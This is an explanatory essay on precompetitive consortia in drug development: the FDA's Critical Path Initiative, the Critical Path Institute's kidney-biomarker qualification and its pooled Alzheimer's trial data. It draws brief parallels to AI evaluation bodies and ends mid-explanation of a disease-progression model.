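# Precompetitive consortia for shared evaluation science, from the Critical Path Institute to AI

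## Why the FDA asked drug companies to build evaluation tools together

A precompetitive consortium is a standing group of organisations, including rivals, that do research together because they all need the results and none expects the results to give it a lasting advantage. Chip manufacturers, cable television companies and the developers of high-definition television have all run such collaborations, as Woosley, Myers and Goodsaid noted in *The Critical Path Institute's Approach to Precompetitive Sharing and Advancing Regulatory Science* (2010). The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a nonprofit in Tucson, Arizona, has hosted consortia in medicine since 2005. They work on evaluation science, the study of how to measure whether a product is safe and does what its maker claims. They work alongside the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines may go on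 sale.

Several bodies now bring AI developers together for similar work: the NIST AI Consortium, convened by a US government standards institute; MLCommons, an industry association; and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members train the most capable general-purpose models. How much they can learn from the drug consortia depends on why those consortia formed. Their history starts with a complaint from the FDA.

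### The complaint of 2004

In March 2004 the FDA published a white paper, *Innovation or Stagnation*, about what it called the pipeline problem. Public and private spending on biomedical research had climbed for years and scientists had sequenced the human genome, but from 2000 companies submitted fewer new drugs to regulators. Estimates of the cost of bringing one medicine to market ranged from $0.8 billion to $1.7 billion. A compound entering Phase 1, the first round of tests in people, had about an 8 percent chance of reaching the market, down from a historical rate of about 14 percent.

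The FDA took these success rates from an article in a pharmaceutical business magazine. In its next sentence, it claimed only that a drug entering trials in 2000 was no more likely to succeed than one entering in 1985, which is stagnation, not decline. At a 2010 workshop, summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research*, John Wagner of the drug company Merck cited an analysis of ten large companies over 1991–2000 that put the rate at about 11 percent overall and 5 percent for cancer drugs. So the level the FDA gave was roughly right, but whether the rate had fallen, and by how much, is less clear.

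The FDA argued that the science of testing drugs had lagged behind the science of discovering them. It used "critical path" to mean everything between choosing a candidate drug and selling the product: showing that it is safe and helps patients, and learning to manufacture it reliably at scale. Discovery used genomics and computers, while testing still relied on animal studies and observation of trial patients, methods that had changed little in decades.

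The old methods missed some harms and predicted others that never appeared. Animal studies had a good record of protecting trial volunteers, but they could miss the particular harm that later ended a drug's development. Other early tests raised false alarms, so companies may have dropped good candidates. One company estimated that liver toxicity discovered in clinical trials had cost it more than $2 billion in a decade. The FDA cited a consultancy's estimate that a 10 percent improvement in predicting failures before human trials could save $100 million per drug.

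The agency also had an example from HIV of how better measurements could speed up drug development. It brought together the organisations that held the relevant data, analysed the data with industry and academic scientists, and agreed to accept counts of CD4 cells (the immune cells that the virus destroys) as evidence that a drug worked. It later accepted measurements of the amount of virus in the blood as well. Companies could then show a benefit without waiting for patients to fall ill or die, and some antiviral drugs went from first human use to market in as little as three and a half years.

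Others explained the pipeline problem differently. Some thought genomics was too immature to deliver drugs yet, while others blamed companies' business decisions or the FDA's own requirements. Woodcock and Woosley list these views in *The FDA Critical Path Initiative and Its Influence on New Drug Development* (2008), and they acknowledge why better tests appealed to the agency. Critics accused the FDA, often at the same time, of stifling innovation and of setting its standards too low. Better tests offered a way to satisfy both camps without changing the standards.

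A regulator has an obvious interest in that diagnosis, and the two writers were not neutral either. Janet Woodcock directed the Critical Path Initiative at the FDA, and Raymond Woosley was president of C-Path. But their central factual claim is true, since trial staff were checking for drug toxicity with blood chemistry tests and blood counts that had been available for decades.

### Nobody's job

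Better tests were lacking despite their value because, according to Woodcock and Woosley, "no one is charged" with improving the science of drug development. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, pays for innovative biomedical science, so academics concentrate on that too. Companies develop products and the FDA judges them, but the FDA had neither a mandate nor a budget for improving how companies test them. The work also required more disciplines and sectors than a single laboratory or firm could supply.

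It is odd that the companies left this gap open, because they were the ones losing money. A hypothetical example shows why they did. Suppose one company could spend $30 million to prove that a new blood test catches liver damage earlier than existing tests, and the test would save each of ten companies, including that one, $10 million in failed trials. The industry would save $100 million for $30 million, but the company that paid would save only $10 million, a net loss of $20 million.

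A company could try to keep the test to itself, but the test would lose much of its value, because a result on a test the FDA has never examined will persuade few people there. Once the agency has examined the test and announced what it accepts, every rival can use it. If the ten companies split the cost, each pays $3 million and saves $10 million, leaving aside for now the temptation to let the other nine pay.

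Woodcock and Woosley observe that makers of diagnostic tests seldom earn enough from them to fund extensive clinical trials, and that drug companies rarely develop a new test together with a new drug. The FDA's white paper describes a case in which sharing the cost worked. Researchers needed about 40,000 patients to find out whether digital mammography detected breast cancer more accurately than film, and no company could run a study of that size. The FDA proposed that four companies each study 10,000 patients under a common protocol. The companies and the National Cancer Institute shared the cost, each company could use the results for its own machine, and the pooled data were enough to compare digital mammography with film.

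People in the field call this kind of work precompetitive. A test method counts as precompetitive because all the rivals need it and none of them expects to win customers by owning it. The Institute of Medicine's summary repeats a definition from the political scientist Stephen Weber, "competitors sharing early stages of research that benefit all", but "early" is misleading here because companies use test methods right up to the end of a drug's development. Woosley's slides *Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements* (2010) list what drug companies could share on this basis: definitions of data items, performance standards, methods for testing safety and efficacy, and knowledge of diseases, but not the drugs themselves.

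Competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves, and drug companies were also reluctant to share test results. Wechsler reported in *FDA Outlines Critical Path Opportunities* (2006) that C-Path's first consortium needed dozens of lawyers and a lot of paperwork to define an area where members could collaborate without breaking antitrust rules. James Shannon, then head of drug development at Novartis, warned her that such projects could collapse if some participants did not contribute their share or fought over intellectual property.

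American chip makers had faced both problems in SEMATECH, the research consortium they founded in 1987 while losing market share to Japan and other countries. Each member initially owed 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A member could patent what it invented there only if it let all the other members use the invention royalty-free. Precompetitive work can therefore involve large bills and private patents, provided the members agree on the terms beforehand.

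### A list of 76 projects

In the white paper, the FDA promised a list of the most pressing problems in drug testing, but the list was slow to arrive. In January 2006 the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive ran an article titled *What Ever Happened to Critical Path*, in which Woodcock replied that "a lot of things worth doing can't happen quickly." By then, more than 100 groups had commented on the white paper, and the FDA had asked its own reviewers which obstacles they saw repeatedly across companies.

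The resulting *Critical Path Opportunities Report & List*, published in March 2006, listed 76 projects under six topics: better evaluation tools, clinical trials, computing and statistics, manufacturing, urgent public health needs such as new antibiotics and defences against bioterrorism, and medicines for children. The FDA did not rank the projects, but it reported strong agreement among the people it consulted that new biomarkers (the main focus of the first topic) and more efficient trials mattered most.

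Some of the projects were almost clerical, such as agreeing on case report forms, which trial staff use to record each patient's data. Others were ambitious, such as simulating a trial on a computer before enrolling anyone, or using pooled records of past patients to reduce the number who must go without the new drug. According to Wechsler, the FDA and companies had also discussed a public database of failed trials, so that firms could avoid repeating each other's mistakes.

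The list came without money, and Congress did not fund the initiative directly until 2008, according to the FDA's *Critical Path Initiative 2009* (2009). In its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the initiative, the agency said it expected outside organisations to lead the projects and would help bring partners together as its resources allowed. When the list came out, Woodcock asked companies to report the barriers they met as they joined consortia. "We don't really know yet because we are so early in this process," she said, as quoted in the trade publication Pink Sheet (2006).

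The FDA also reported an expert estimate that the new tools, if built, would modernise drug development by 2010. That was far too hopeful. In a table that mentions events as late as 2015, C-Path claims significant contributions to 19 of the 76 projects and marks most of them as ongoing.

The agency had something to offer in place of money. It saw failures from every company, which no single company could do, although confidentiality kept it from publishing most of them. It had no product to sell, so it could host meetings between rivals as a neutral party. Above all, it could promise to accept a new tool's results as valid evidence when it reviewed a drug. That promise changes the calculation in the liver example, because a test the FDA accepts is worth far more to a company than one that works well but lacks FDA acceptance.

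### How a regulator accepts a tool

Three terms describe what such a promise covers, and they recur throughout the history of the drug consortia.

A biomarker is a measurable sign of a biological state, such as blood cholesterol, the size of a tumour on a scan, or a urine protein that rises when the kidney is damaged. A few biomarkers, called surrogate endpoints, can substitute for the outcome that patients care about, as CD4 counts did for HIV. Woodcock and Woosley expected most new biomarkers to have more modest uses, such as giving early warning of toxicity or identifying the patients most likely to respond to a drug.

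Qualification is a regulator's formal finding that companies can rely on a tool for a stated use in drug development. Unlike drug approval, it applies to a method, so companies other than the one that produced the evidence can use the method too. The idea was new when Woodcock and Woosley wrote. They described it as working out the clinical significance of a biomarker "in a specific context", and said that companies and doctors made little use of existing biomarkers because there was no practical process for doing this.

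The context of use is the purpose, population and conditions for which the regulator has accepted the tool. For example, a genetic test might qualify as a way of choosing which patients to enrol in a trial, but that would not allow a company to offer a change in the test result as proof that its drug works. The evidence required depends on the context of use, and Woodcock and Woosley noted that most uses need far less than a surrogate endpoint does. A consortium can therefore begin with a narrow claim that its members have the resources to prove, although the tool will then be accepted only for that narrow use.

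### C-Path and its money

The University of Arizona was the first to respond to the FDA's call for partners. It offered to create a nonprofit institute whose only job would be to work with the agency on the Critical Path Initiative. The state funded a planning grant in 2004, and the university and SRI International, a nonprofit research company, contributed their scientists' time. The institute, C-Path, incorporated in January 2005 and began operating that July, with a $10 million, five-year commitment from the City of Tucson, Pima County, neighbouring municipalities and private foundations in Arizona. It had four full-time employees in its first fiscal year, according to the *2013 Critical Path Institute Annual Report* (2013).

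The local backers had their own economic reasons for paying. Arizona had put $2 billion into biotechnology and wanted a return. When Science Foundation Arizona gave C-Path another $9 million in November 2008, its president spoke of spin-off companies and of making the state attractive to the global pharmaceutical industry, as the Flinn Foundation reported in *Science Foundation Arizona awards C-Path $9 million* (2008). These interests did not depend on whether the FDA accepted a particular test or approved a particular drug.

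Independence of that sort was the point of the design. Woodcock and Woosley present C-Path as a neutral third party "without financial support from the regulated industry", and say that this, together with its focus on process and not products, allowed FDA staff to take part without a conflict of interest. C-Path applied three tests before it took on a project:

- The project had to have champions inside the FDA. Woodcock and Woosley call this the essential requirement.
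- At least two companies had to be willing to work on it together.
- Some outside source had to fund it, independent of commercial interests.

They do not explain the first two, but the reasons are easy to guess. A tool nobody at the FDA wants is unlikely to get through qualification, and a project that attracts only one company looks like help with that company's product.

The third test later changed. A diagram of C-Path's income in Woosley's 2010 slides shows "Regulated Industry" paying "consortia fees for research", alongside foundations and government agencies. The diagram is still titled "C-Path's Neutral Funding". C-Path therefore began taking industry fees at some point between the 2008 account and 2010, and at first the fees paid for research.

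Woosley gives no reason in the slides, but the timing suggests one. The five-year local commitment was due to end in 2010, and the work had grown well beyond what a city and a county could be expected to support. By then C-Path's consortia included 28 major drug companies and more than 600 scientists.

Carolyn Compton succeeded Woosley in 2012, and within six months she had rewritten the funding rules so that fees from large drug companies could also cover C-Path's overhead. The Pink Sheet reported in *Critical Path Institute's New Business Model* (2012) that she made the change because government funding was drying up. In an undated account of its finances, C-Path says its revenue comes in roughly equal thirds from federal grants, private foundations and industry membership fees.

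By that stage, C-Path was neutral in a weaker sense than at its founding. It still calls itself a "neutral convener", a host with no product of its own, but the companies whose drugs the FDA regulates help pay its running costs, which brings back some of the conflict of interest that the founders had tried to keep out. The danger is smaller than with a single sponsor, because the fees come from many rivals and a test that favors one company's drug doesn't help the others. Rivals can still share an interest in easier tests, but public and charitable funding and the FDA's own review of the evidence help protect against that.

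### What an AI evaluation is

In AI, the counterpart of a drug test is an evaluation, which has five parts. The first is a set of items, such as exam questions, software bugs to fix or requests that a safe system should refuse. The second is a particular version of a model. The third is the prompting and tools, meaning the instructions the model receives, the number of attempts it gets, and whether it can run code or search the web. The fourth is a scorer, which can be an answer key, a program, a person or another AI model, and which decides whether each response is good enough. The fifth is the score, which summarises the results, often as a percentage. Changing any of the first four can change the score, so two laboratories that report scores on the same items may have measured different things. Developers run evaluations on their own models before and after release. Government bodies such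 as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test some models, as do nonprofits such as METR. University groups and MLCommons publish benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items with a scoring rule that anyone can use to compare systems. Much of the testing of a new model still takes place inside the company that built it, with items and settings that outsiders cannot fully inspect.

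## Kidney safety tests: companies check each other's methods

C-Path announced its first consortium, the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium (PSTC), in March 2006, the same month the FDA published its list of 76 projects. Drug companies had developed their own laboratory methods for spotting compounds that damage an organ. Through the PSTC, they planned to share these methods and try out one another's, since a method is more credible if it also works in a rival's laboratory. The PSTC's kidney group, the first to take its results to regulators, did less of this mutual checking than the plan suggests.

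### Why the blood tests give a late warning

For over a century, doctors have monitored kidneys by testing blood for urea nitrogen and creatinine, two waste products that build up when the kidneys filter them out more slowly. But kidneys have spare capacity, which is one reason the tests are insensitive to physical damage, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Accelerating the Development of Biomarkers for Drug Safety* (2009). Levels of both substances can also change for reasons unrelated to the kidneys, as Griffin, Faubel and Edelstein note in *Biomarkers of drug-induced kidney toxicity* (2019). In one rat study at Novartis, a liver poison raised creatinine in animals with undamaged kidneys, apparently because their muscles were breaking down.

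Toxicologists can avoid the problem in rats by killing the animal and examining its kidney under a microscope, but doctors running a drug trial do not routinely take kidney biopsies from volunteers. A company whose drug harms rat kidneys has no reliable way to watch for early harm in people, so it may abandon the drug. Some of those decisions are probably mistakes, because according to the Institute of Medicine only 40 to 60 percent of harmful findings in animals predict harm in human trials. Merck ranked kidney damage second to liver damage as a cause of failed drugs.

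Proteins in urine offered a more direct signal. A kidney filters blood through tiny knots of vessels called glomeruli, and long tubules take back what the body needs. The tubules make kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1). Vaidya, Ozer and colleagues (2010) found in *Kidney Injury Molecule-1 Outperforms Traditional Biomarkers of Kidney Injury* that the KIM-1 gene is almost inactive in a healthy rat kidney and becomes more than 100 times as active after a toxic injury. Part of the protein then breaks off into the urine. Cystatin C normally passes through the glomeruli and the tubules reabsorb nearly all of it, so it appears in urine when the tubules fail or when protein leaking through damaged glomeruli overwhelms them.

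### How the kidney project worked

The kidney group considered 22 proteins and had enough data to make claims about seven. Thirteen drug companies had scientists in the group, but the rat data came from only two of them, Merck and Novartis, and from an FDA laboratory. *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009) assessed the evidence for the FDA and described the studies in detail.

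Each laboratory gave rats compounds known to damage the kidney, such as the cancer drug cisplatin and the antibiotic gentamicin. Most studies used several doses and lasted one to three weeks. Staff collected urine and blood and then killed the animals. A pathologist examined one thin slice of one kidney from each rat and graded the damage, usually from 0 (normal) to 5 (massive). This grade was the reference for judging every test, so a rat counted as injured if the pathologist saw damage, whatever its blood or urine showed. The two companies also dosed some rats with compounds that harm other organs, to see whether the kidney tests would give false alarms.

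| | Novartis | Merck | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat strain | Han Wistar | Mostly Sprague Dawley | Sprague Dawley |
| Kidney-damaging compounds | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Compounds that spare the kidney | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| New urine markers | KIM-1, clusterin, total protein, cystatin C, β2-microglobulin | KIM-1, albumin, trefoil factor-3 | KIM-1 |

The group sent its evidence to the FDA and the European Medicines Agency on 15 June 2007. Four weeks later it met both agencies, along with Japan's regulator, and received a list of gaps to fill. The reviewers wanted to know, for example, whether heavy metals in the urine would interfere with the measurements. They later asked whether the new tests would still outperform the old ones when the damage was slight. The group replied in eight further submissions, the last in late November.

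The FDA was therefore adviser, contributor and judge at once. Sauer, Walker and Porter (2015), who were C-Path employees, defend this closeness in *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*. They argue that a qualified test benefits companies, regulators and the public, whereas the profit from an approved drug goes to one firm. They also argue that the agencies still assess the evidence independently. The FDA's published review supports the second point, because much of it is about flaws in the studies.

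### What the members shared and what they kept

The kidney group gave regulators the consortium's charter with its first submission. Members pay a fee and contribute research in kind, according to Sauer and colleagues.

The companies could share their kidney data without exposing their products. The ten compounds in Novartis's KIM-1 studies were well-known drugs and laboratory poisons, so the company did not have to reveal anything it was developing. Merck identified one of its compounds only as "carbapenem A". The FDA published the combined results but kept the spreadsheets of individual rats' results on a restricted-access server.

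Some of the testing method also stayed private. A contractor measured KIM-1 for Novartis and interpreted the readings with its own proprietary software, so another laboratory could not fully reproduce the analysis. This was an awkward gap in a project meant to establish a common test. Blank and colleagues noted that the submission did not mention any validation of the software.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

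The researchers compared the tests on sensitivity, the share of injured animals that a test detects, and specificity, the share of uninjured animals that test negative.

In an invented example, four rats with damaged kidneys have urine protein levels of 9, 8, 6 and 4, and four rats with normal-looking kidneys have levels of 5, 3, 2 and 1. If the laboratory treats any level above 5.5 as a sign of injury, it catches three of the four injured rats (75 percent sensitivity) and clears all four others (100 percent specificity). If it lowers the cut-off to 3.5, it catches all four injured rats but also flags one of the others, so sensitivity rises to 100 percent and specificity falls to 75 percent.

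A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off for every possible cut-off, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen injured rat has a higher level than a randomly chosen uninjured one. In the example, the injured rat has the higher level in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.94. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

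The result also depends on which animals are included. Suppose the healthy-looking rat with a level of 5 had received a kidney poison. Its reading might be a false alarm, but the pathologist saw only one slice, so the damage could have been elsewhere, or the protein might have risen before any damage became visible. The PSTC preferred to leave such rats out, which it called exclusion analysis. In the example, leaving out this rat raises the AUC from 0.94 to a perfect 1.

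The FDA's reviewers preferred inclusion analysis, which keeps these rats and counts any raised readings as false positives. Nobody had shown, in enough animals and with enough tissue, that a high reading without visible damage predicts damage later. Inclusion is safer for a new test because exclusion removes the animals on which the test and the reference disagree.

### How well the new tests performed

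Vaidya and colleagues brought together 17 rat studies of KIM-1: ten from Novartis with 739 animals, six from Merck, and one in which researchers cut off the blood supply to both kidneys for 20 minutes. The table gives their main results. The detection rates are sensitivities at a cut-off at which 95 percent of uninjured rats test negative.

| | KIM-1 | Urea nitrogen | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|
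| Novartis, AUC (exclusion) | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Novartis, AUC (inclusion) | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Novartis, injured rats detected | 79% | 52% | 44% |
| Novartis, mildest damage detected | 71% | 48% | 29% |
| Merck, AUC (exclusion) | over 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Merck, injured rats detected | 99% | 71% | 68% |
| Merck, mildest damage detected | 99% | 45% | 20% |

KIM-1 performed best in every comparison, and in Merck's data its advantage was largest for mild damage, where an early warning is most useful. At Novartis, the exclusion and inclusion analyses gave similar results, even though the exclusion analysis used only 415 of the 739 rats. Merck's figures are more impressive but come from fewer animals, including only 20 injured rats for the mildest damage.

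KIM-1 did not always reflect kidney damage. It missed 14 rats with mild damage from furosemide, a drug that increases urine output. In an FDA experiment with mercury, KIM-1 rose with the dose until the highest one. At that dose, it increased by less than creatinine, even though the kidneys had the worst possible damage score. Blank and colleagues suggested that dying cells may have stopped making the protein, or that mercury may have interfered with its release or measurement. There were only three rats at each dose, but the result suggests that a low KIM-1 level may not mean the kidney is healthy.

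The other six markers had less support. *Urinary clusterin, cystatin C, beta2-microglobulin and total protein as markers* (2010) drew on ten studies and reported that clusterin outperformed both blood tests at detecting damage to the tubules, and that the other three outperformed them at detecting damage to the glomeruli. The FDA's reviewers had judged total protein less favorably, since it outperformed creatinine but not urea nitrogen in the inclusion analysis. Trefoil factor-3, which falls after an injury instead of rising, outperformed neither blood test, and the PSTC claimed only that it added information to them.

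### How far the companies checked each other

KIM-1 was the only new marker that more than one site measured. Merck supplied all the data for two of the other six, and Novartis for the remaining four.

KIM-1 was an academic invention that Merck and Novartis had in effect tested side by side, not a method that one company had lent to another. Joseph Bonventre, a Harvard researcher, had helped discover the gene. A Boston hospital where he worked measured KIM-1 for Merck, and he supplied the antibodies that the contractor used to measure it for Novartis.

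Still, the results agreed closely despite the different rat strains. At 95 percent specificity, the cut-off was 1.87 times the normal level in Novartis's rats, 1.88 times in Merck's and 1.77 times in the FDA's. That is good evidence that the marker works in more than one laboratory. It is weaker evidence about the measurement itself, because no two laboratories analysed portions of the same urine sample.

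The reference standard also had a weakness, because most of the pathologists knew which rats had received which dose. This is normal in drug safety studies, but it could have influenced how they graded faint damage. The FDA proposed that Merck and Novartis exchange slides and grade each other's. That would have been the project's most direct check of one company by another, but the PSTC instead sent 256 slides to a pathologist at SRI International, the research company that had helped create C-Path.

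The second reading was itself flawed. The pathologist used a different grading scale from the PSTC's and ignored its agreed vocabulary, and the companies' slide numbering could have revealed the dose groups. The reading still exposed a large disagreement, with the outside pathologist seeing at least slight damage in 53 of the 57 rats in which Novartis's pathologists had seen none. With the new grades, the AUC for KIM-1 in those Novartis studies fell from 0.95 to 0.82, while the AUC for creatinine fell only from 0.66 to 0.62.

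KIM-1 therefore kept a smaller lead over the blood tests. Albumin no longer clearly outperformed either blood test in the inclusion analysis when the outside pathologist's grades were used for Merck's rats. The FDA still accepted albumin, but for a use that did not require it to outperform them.

### What the regulators accepted in 2008

On 14 April 2008, the FDA accepted all seven markers for detecting sudden drug-induced kidney injury in rats. The decision came ten months after the first submission and about two years after C-Path announced the consortium. Janet Woodcock signed the decision letter, *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity*, as head of the FDA's drug centre. The FDA assigned KIM-1, albumin, clusterin and trefoil factor-3 to damage in the tubules, and total protein, β2-microglobulin and cystatin C to damage in the glomeruli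 or failure of the tubules to reabsorb protein. *Aminoglycoside-induced nephrotoxicity in children* records that the European and Japanese regulators also accepted the seven markers.

Companies could choose whether to use the markers, but they still had to run the two blood tests and examine the tissue. The PSTC had also proposed using five of the markers in early human trials of drugs that had harmed animals' kidneys. The FDA declined to qualify any of them for routine monitoring of people, although a company could agree on their use with the agency's reviewers for a particular drug. The reviewers said the markers were not ready to be used as the main test for kidney injury in a trial or as the basis for deciding when doctors should stop giving a drug.

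So in rats, the new tests did not replace existing ones or save work, but companies now knew how the FDA would treat them. The Institute of Medicine noted that companies had few incentives, and many disincentives, to add unqualified tests to studies they would submit to regulators. One likely disincentive is that an unexplained reading can raise questions about an otherwise promising drug. After the letter, companies could collect more data on the seven markers with less fear of raising such questions, and the FDA had said it would consider wider uses as evidence accumulated.

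### Lessons from the pilot

Both sides treated the submission as a trial run for qualification, and Blank and colleagues devoted much of their review to what the next group should do differently. Their main criticism was that Merck and Novartis had used study designs suited to describing what a compound does to an animal rather than to evaluating a marker. Many of the studies also looked exploratory. The reviewers wanted future groups to design studies around a marker and state in advance what they expected to find.

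They also wanted pathologists to grade the tissue without knowing the test results and, ideally, the doses. Pathologists would need several slices from each kidney, since nobody had shown that one slice was enough. Lower doses would also help, because many rats had such extensive damage by the time they died that it was hard to tell which part of the kidney a marker reflected.

Another problem was that the three sites had only two test compounds in common, cisplatin and gentamicin, and shared no harmless comparison compound. Merck had not measured KIM-1 in any of its nine studies of compounds that do not harm the kidney, so the reviewers judged the evidence on false alarms inadequate. By 2010, Vaidya and colleagues had reported two Merck studies in which KIM-1 stayed low while other organs suffered damage, which partly filled this gap.

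Evidence on recovery was also limited. A doctor who stops a drug because a marker has risen needs to know that the marker will fall as the kidney heals. The group had conducted only two recovery studies and provided recovery plots only for albumin.

Some of the recommendations were about data formats. The outside pathologist's findings arrived as word-processor documents, so the FDA's reviewers had to enter them into a spreadsheet by hand before comparing them with the companies' grades. The review recommends a standard format so that regulators can compare markers and eventually combine data from different submitters.

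### From rats to people

The next step was much slower because the human studies lacked a good reference. Without tissue from volunteers, researchers had to compare a new marker with creatinine, the test it was supposed to improve on. If the marker rose and creatinine did not, they couldn't tell whether the rise was a sign of early kidney damage or a false positive.

The PSTC joined with two other partnerships for this work, the Kidney Safety Project of the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health and SAFE-T, a project under Europe's Innovative Medicines Initiative. In 2015 Sauer and colleagues listed eight markers that the three were trying to qualify for clinical use. By then the PSTC had 18 corporate members and six working groups. The FDA and the European agency had also created the Letter of Support, a lesser form of recognition that encourages companies to study promising markers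 not yet ready for qualification. The PSTC was the first to receive one.

In 2018 the FDA accepted a panel of six urine markers for detecting kidney tubule injury in healthy volunteers in Phase 1 trials, according to *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury*. This came ten years after the decision on rats and twelve years after the PSTC's announcement. Three of the six, KIM-1, clusterin and cystatin C, had been among the original seven. The others were osteopontin, NAG and NGAL.

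NAG's inclusion is a little surprising, because it had detected only 56 percent of Merck's injured rats, while KIM-1 detected 99 percent. But a marker that does poorly alone can still make a panel more informative, and results in rats may not carry over to people.

The panel was an advance on the 2008 decision because it applied to human trials, where companies cannot routinely examine kidney tissue under a microscope. But such a test is easiest to interpret in healthy volunteers. Patients in later trials are often already ill, and may have kidney disease. *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury* describes using the panel in Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials of treatments for kidney injury only as a hope.

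The PSTC's liver group had a different problem, since the standard blood tests for liver damage already work well. However, muscle injury can also raise their results, and the tests cannot be used to predict whether a mild liver injury will heal or get worse. One of the group's candidates was glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH), an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells and is scarce in muscle, so it could help doctors decide whether a worrying result came from the liver. GLDH was still a candidate in 2015, nine years after the PSTC's announcement and seven years after the FDA accepted the kidney markers.

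## Alzheimer's disease: rivals pool their placebo patients to model decline

C-Path's kidney project relied on rats, but its work on Alzheimer's disease needed records of people. Drug companies already held thousands of these from their own trials. In 2008 C-Path and the Engelberg Center at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, formed the Coalition Against Major Diseases (CAMD) to build tools for developing drugs against Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. Patricia Dimond reported in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that its members included 15 drug companies, six nonprofits representing patients, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

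More than 90 percent of Alzheimer's trials failed, often for unclear reasons. The drug might not work, or the trial might have been too short or enrolled too few patients or the wrong ones. To plan a better trial, a company needs to know how fast patients decline without its drug, how much they differ and how many will drop out. A company working alone could learn this only from its own past trials and published averages. CAMD's members pooled their records and used them to build a computer model of an Alzheimer's trial.

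### Why the companies shared only control arms

The members shared records from their control arms, the groups that did not receive the experimental drug. Some of these patients took only a placebo, while others also stayed on existing Alzheimer's medicines. CAMD's database contained no drug arms because the coalition handled only precompetitive information. CAMD explained this in its submission to European regulators, which makes up much of the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion of a novel data driven model of disease progression* (2013).

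The companies probably shared only their control patients' records because these describe the disease and the running of a trial, which pose much the same problems for every company. Records from the drug arm would show how well a product worked, at what dose and with what side effects. A rival with a similar compound could use that information, even if the trial had failed.

Companies also gave up little by sharing control records, because they had already paid for the trials. (AI developers may hold comparable material, such as test results for models they have retired.) Dimond reported C-Path's estimate that new trials with as many patients would cost millions of dollars and take more than six years. But because the companies shared only control records, CAMD's modellers had no individual records showing how patients responded to an experimental drug.

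The first version of the database covered more than 4,000 patients from 11 trials, according to C-Path's *Coalition Against Major Diseases Introduces the First Combined Pharmaceutical Trial Data* (2010). The contributors were Abbott, AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Pfizer, Sanofi-Aventis and an academic trial network. By 2013 it covered about 6,500 patients from 24 trials, according to *AD Trial Simulation Tool Receives Regulators' Blessings*, from the news site Alzforum. *Development of a unified clinical trial database for Alzheimer's disease* (2015) reports that nine member organisations had contributed.

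The model used fewer than half of those patients. CAMD fixed its dataset in September 2010, when it had 3,179 suitable patients from nine trials. The EMA's opinion also gives the number as 3,223. In Drug Discovery News' *A landmark for AD* (2013), CAMD's director named five companies behind the nine trials: Pfizer, Abbott, AstraZeneca, Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline. A Pfizer vice president said in the same article that the model was based on records of over 6,000 patients, but that was the size of the later database.

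### Making the records comparable

Raymond Woosley of C-Path told Dimond that when the coalition first looked at the combined data, it could not calculate the patients' average age because investigators had recorded ages in different ways. Each company therefore had to convert its files to a common format, which took two months on average. The format is part of an Alzheimer's data standard. *Accelerating drug development for Alzheimer's disease through the use of data standards* (Neville, Kopko and colleagues, 2017) describes that standard. Software checked each new dataset, and the coalition returned files with errors to the supplier.

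Even the main outcome measure varied. Most Alzheimer's trials used the ADAS-Cog, a set of tests of memory, language and other mental abilities. CAMD told the EMA that most experts assumed the test was the same in every trial, but the companies had used versions with 11, 13 or 14 items. The modellers could extract the same 11 items from every trial. They left out patients' education, which companies had recorded too inconsistently for the new format to standardise, and brain scans and other biomarkers, which many of the trials had not collected.

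Outside researchers later had a similar problem with a different test, the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE). Its maximum is normally 30 points, but some companies had used versions with a maximum of 51 or 56. The common file format put these scores in the same column even though they were not comparable, and the database did not record the maximum for each part of the test. Tishchenko, Riveros and Moscato (2016), in *Alzheimer's disease patient groups derived from a multivariate analysis*, had to infer the scoring systems from the pattern of scores, and could do so for only 3,717 of the 6,500 patients.

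### What each source added

The modellers combined the company records with two sources that did not depend on CAMD's members. One was the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a $60 million partnership of government agencies, companies and nonprofits, which followed volunteers over time without testing a drug on them. The other source was 73 published trials, which reported average results for each group of patients.

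| Source | Patients used | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Company control arms | 3,179 from nine trials | Differences between patients and between trials; dropout; a trial for testing the model |
| ADNI | 186 with Alzheimer's disease | Long-term decline, and how age, sex and genes affect it |
| Published trials | 17,235 from 73 trials | Effects of placebo and of existing drugs |

The number of patients in the published trials is uncertain. The developers later gave a total of 19,972, but the total in the EMA's opinion is 27,895, including 17,235 in groups that the modellers used. The developers' figure is only 20 below the 19,992 patients in an earlier analysis of 52 trials, so they may have confused the two.

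The company records had a narrower role than the publicity suggested. In *The Value of Evidence Synthesis* (2012), the modellers Rogers, Polhamus and colleagues credited the published trials with most of the information on placebo and drug effects, and ADNI with the long-term rate of decline. Anyone could have obtained both sources. The companies added detail about variation among patients, which published averages hide. That detail matters a great deal in planning a trial, because the more patients differ, the more a company needs to enrol to detect a drug's effect.

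### Decline as a curve

ADAS-Cog scores run from 0 to 70, and a higher score means worse impairment. CAMD's modellers used an S-shaped curve, on which the score rises slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near the maximum. They did this because a model that added a fixed number of points each year would eventually predict scores above 70.

They obtained the curve with the logit, a transformation that stretches a limited scale into an unlimited one. For a score S, the logit of S/70 is the natural logarithm of S divided by (70 − S). The model treats this quantity as approximately a straight line over time:

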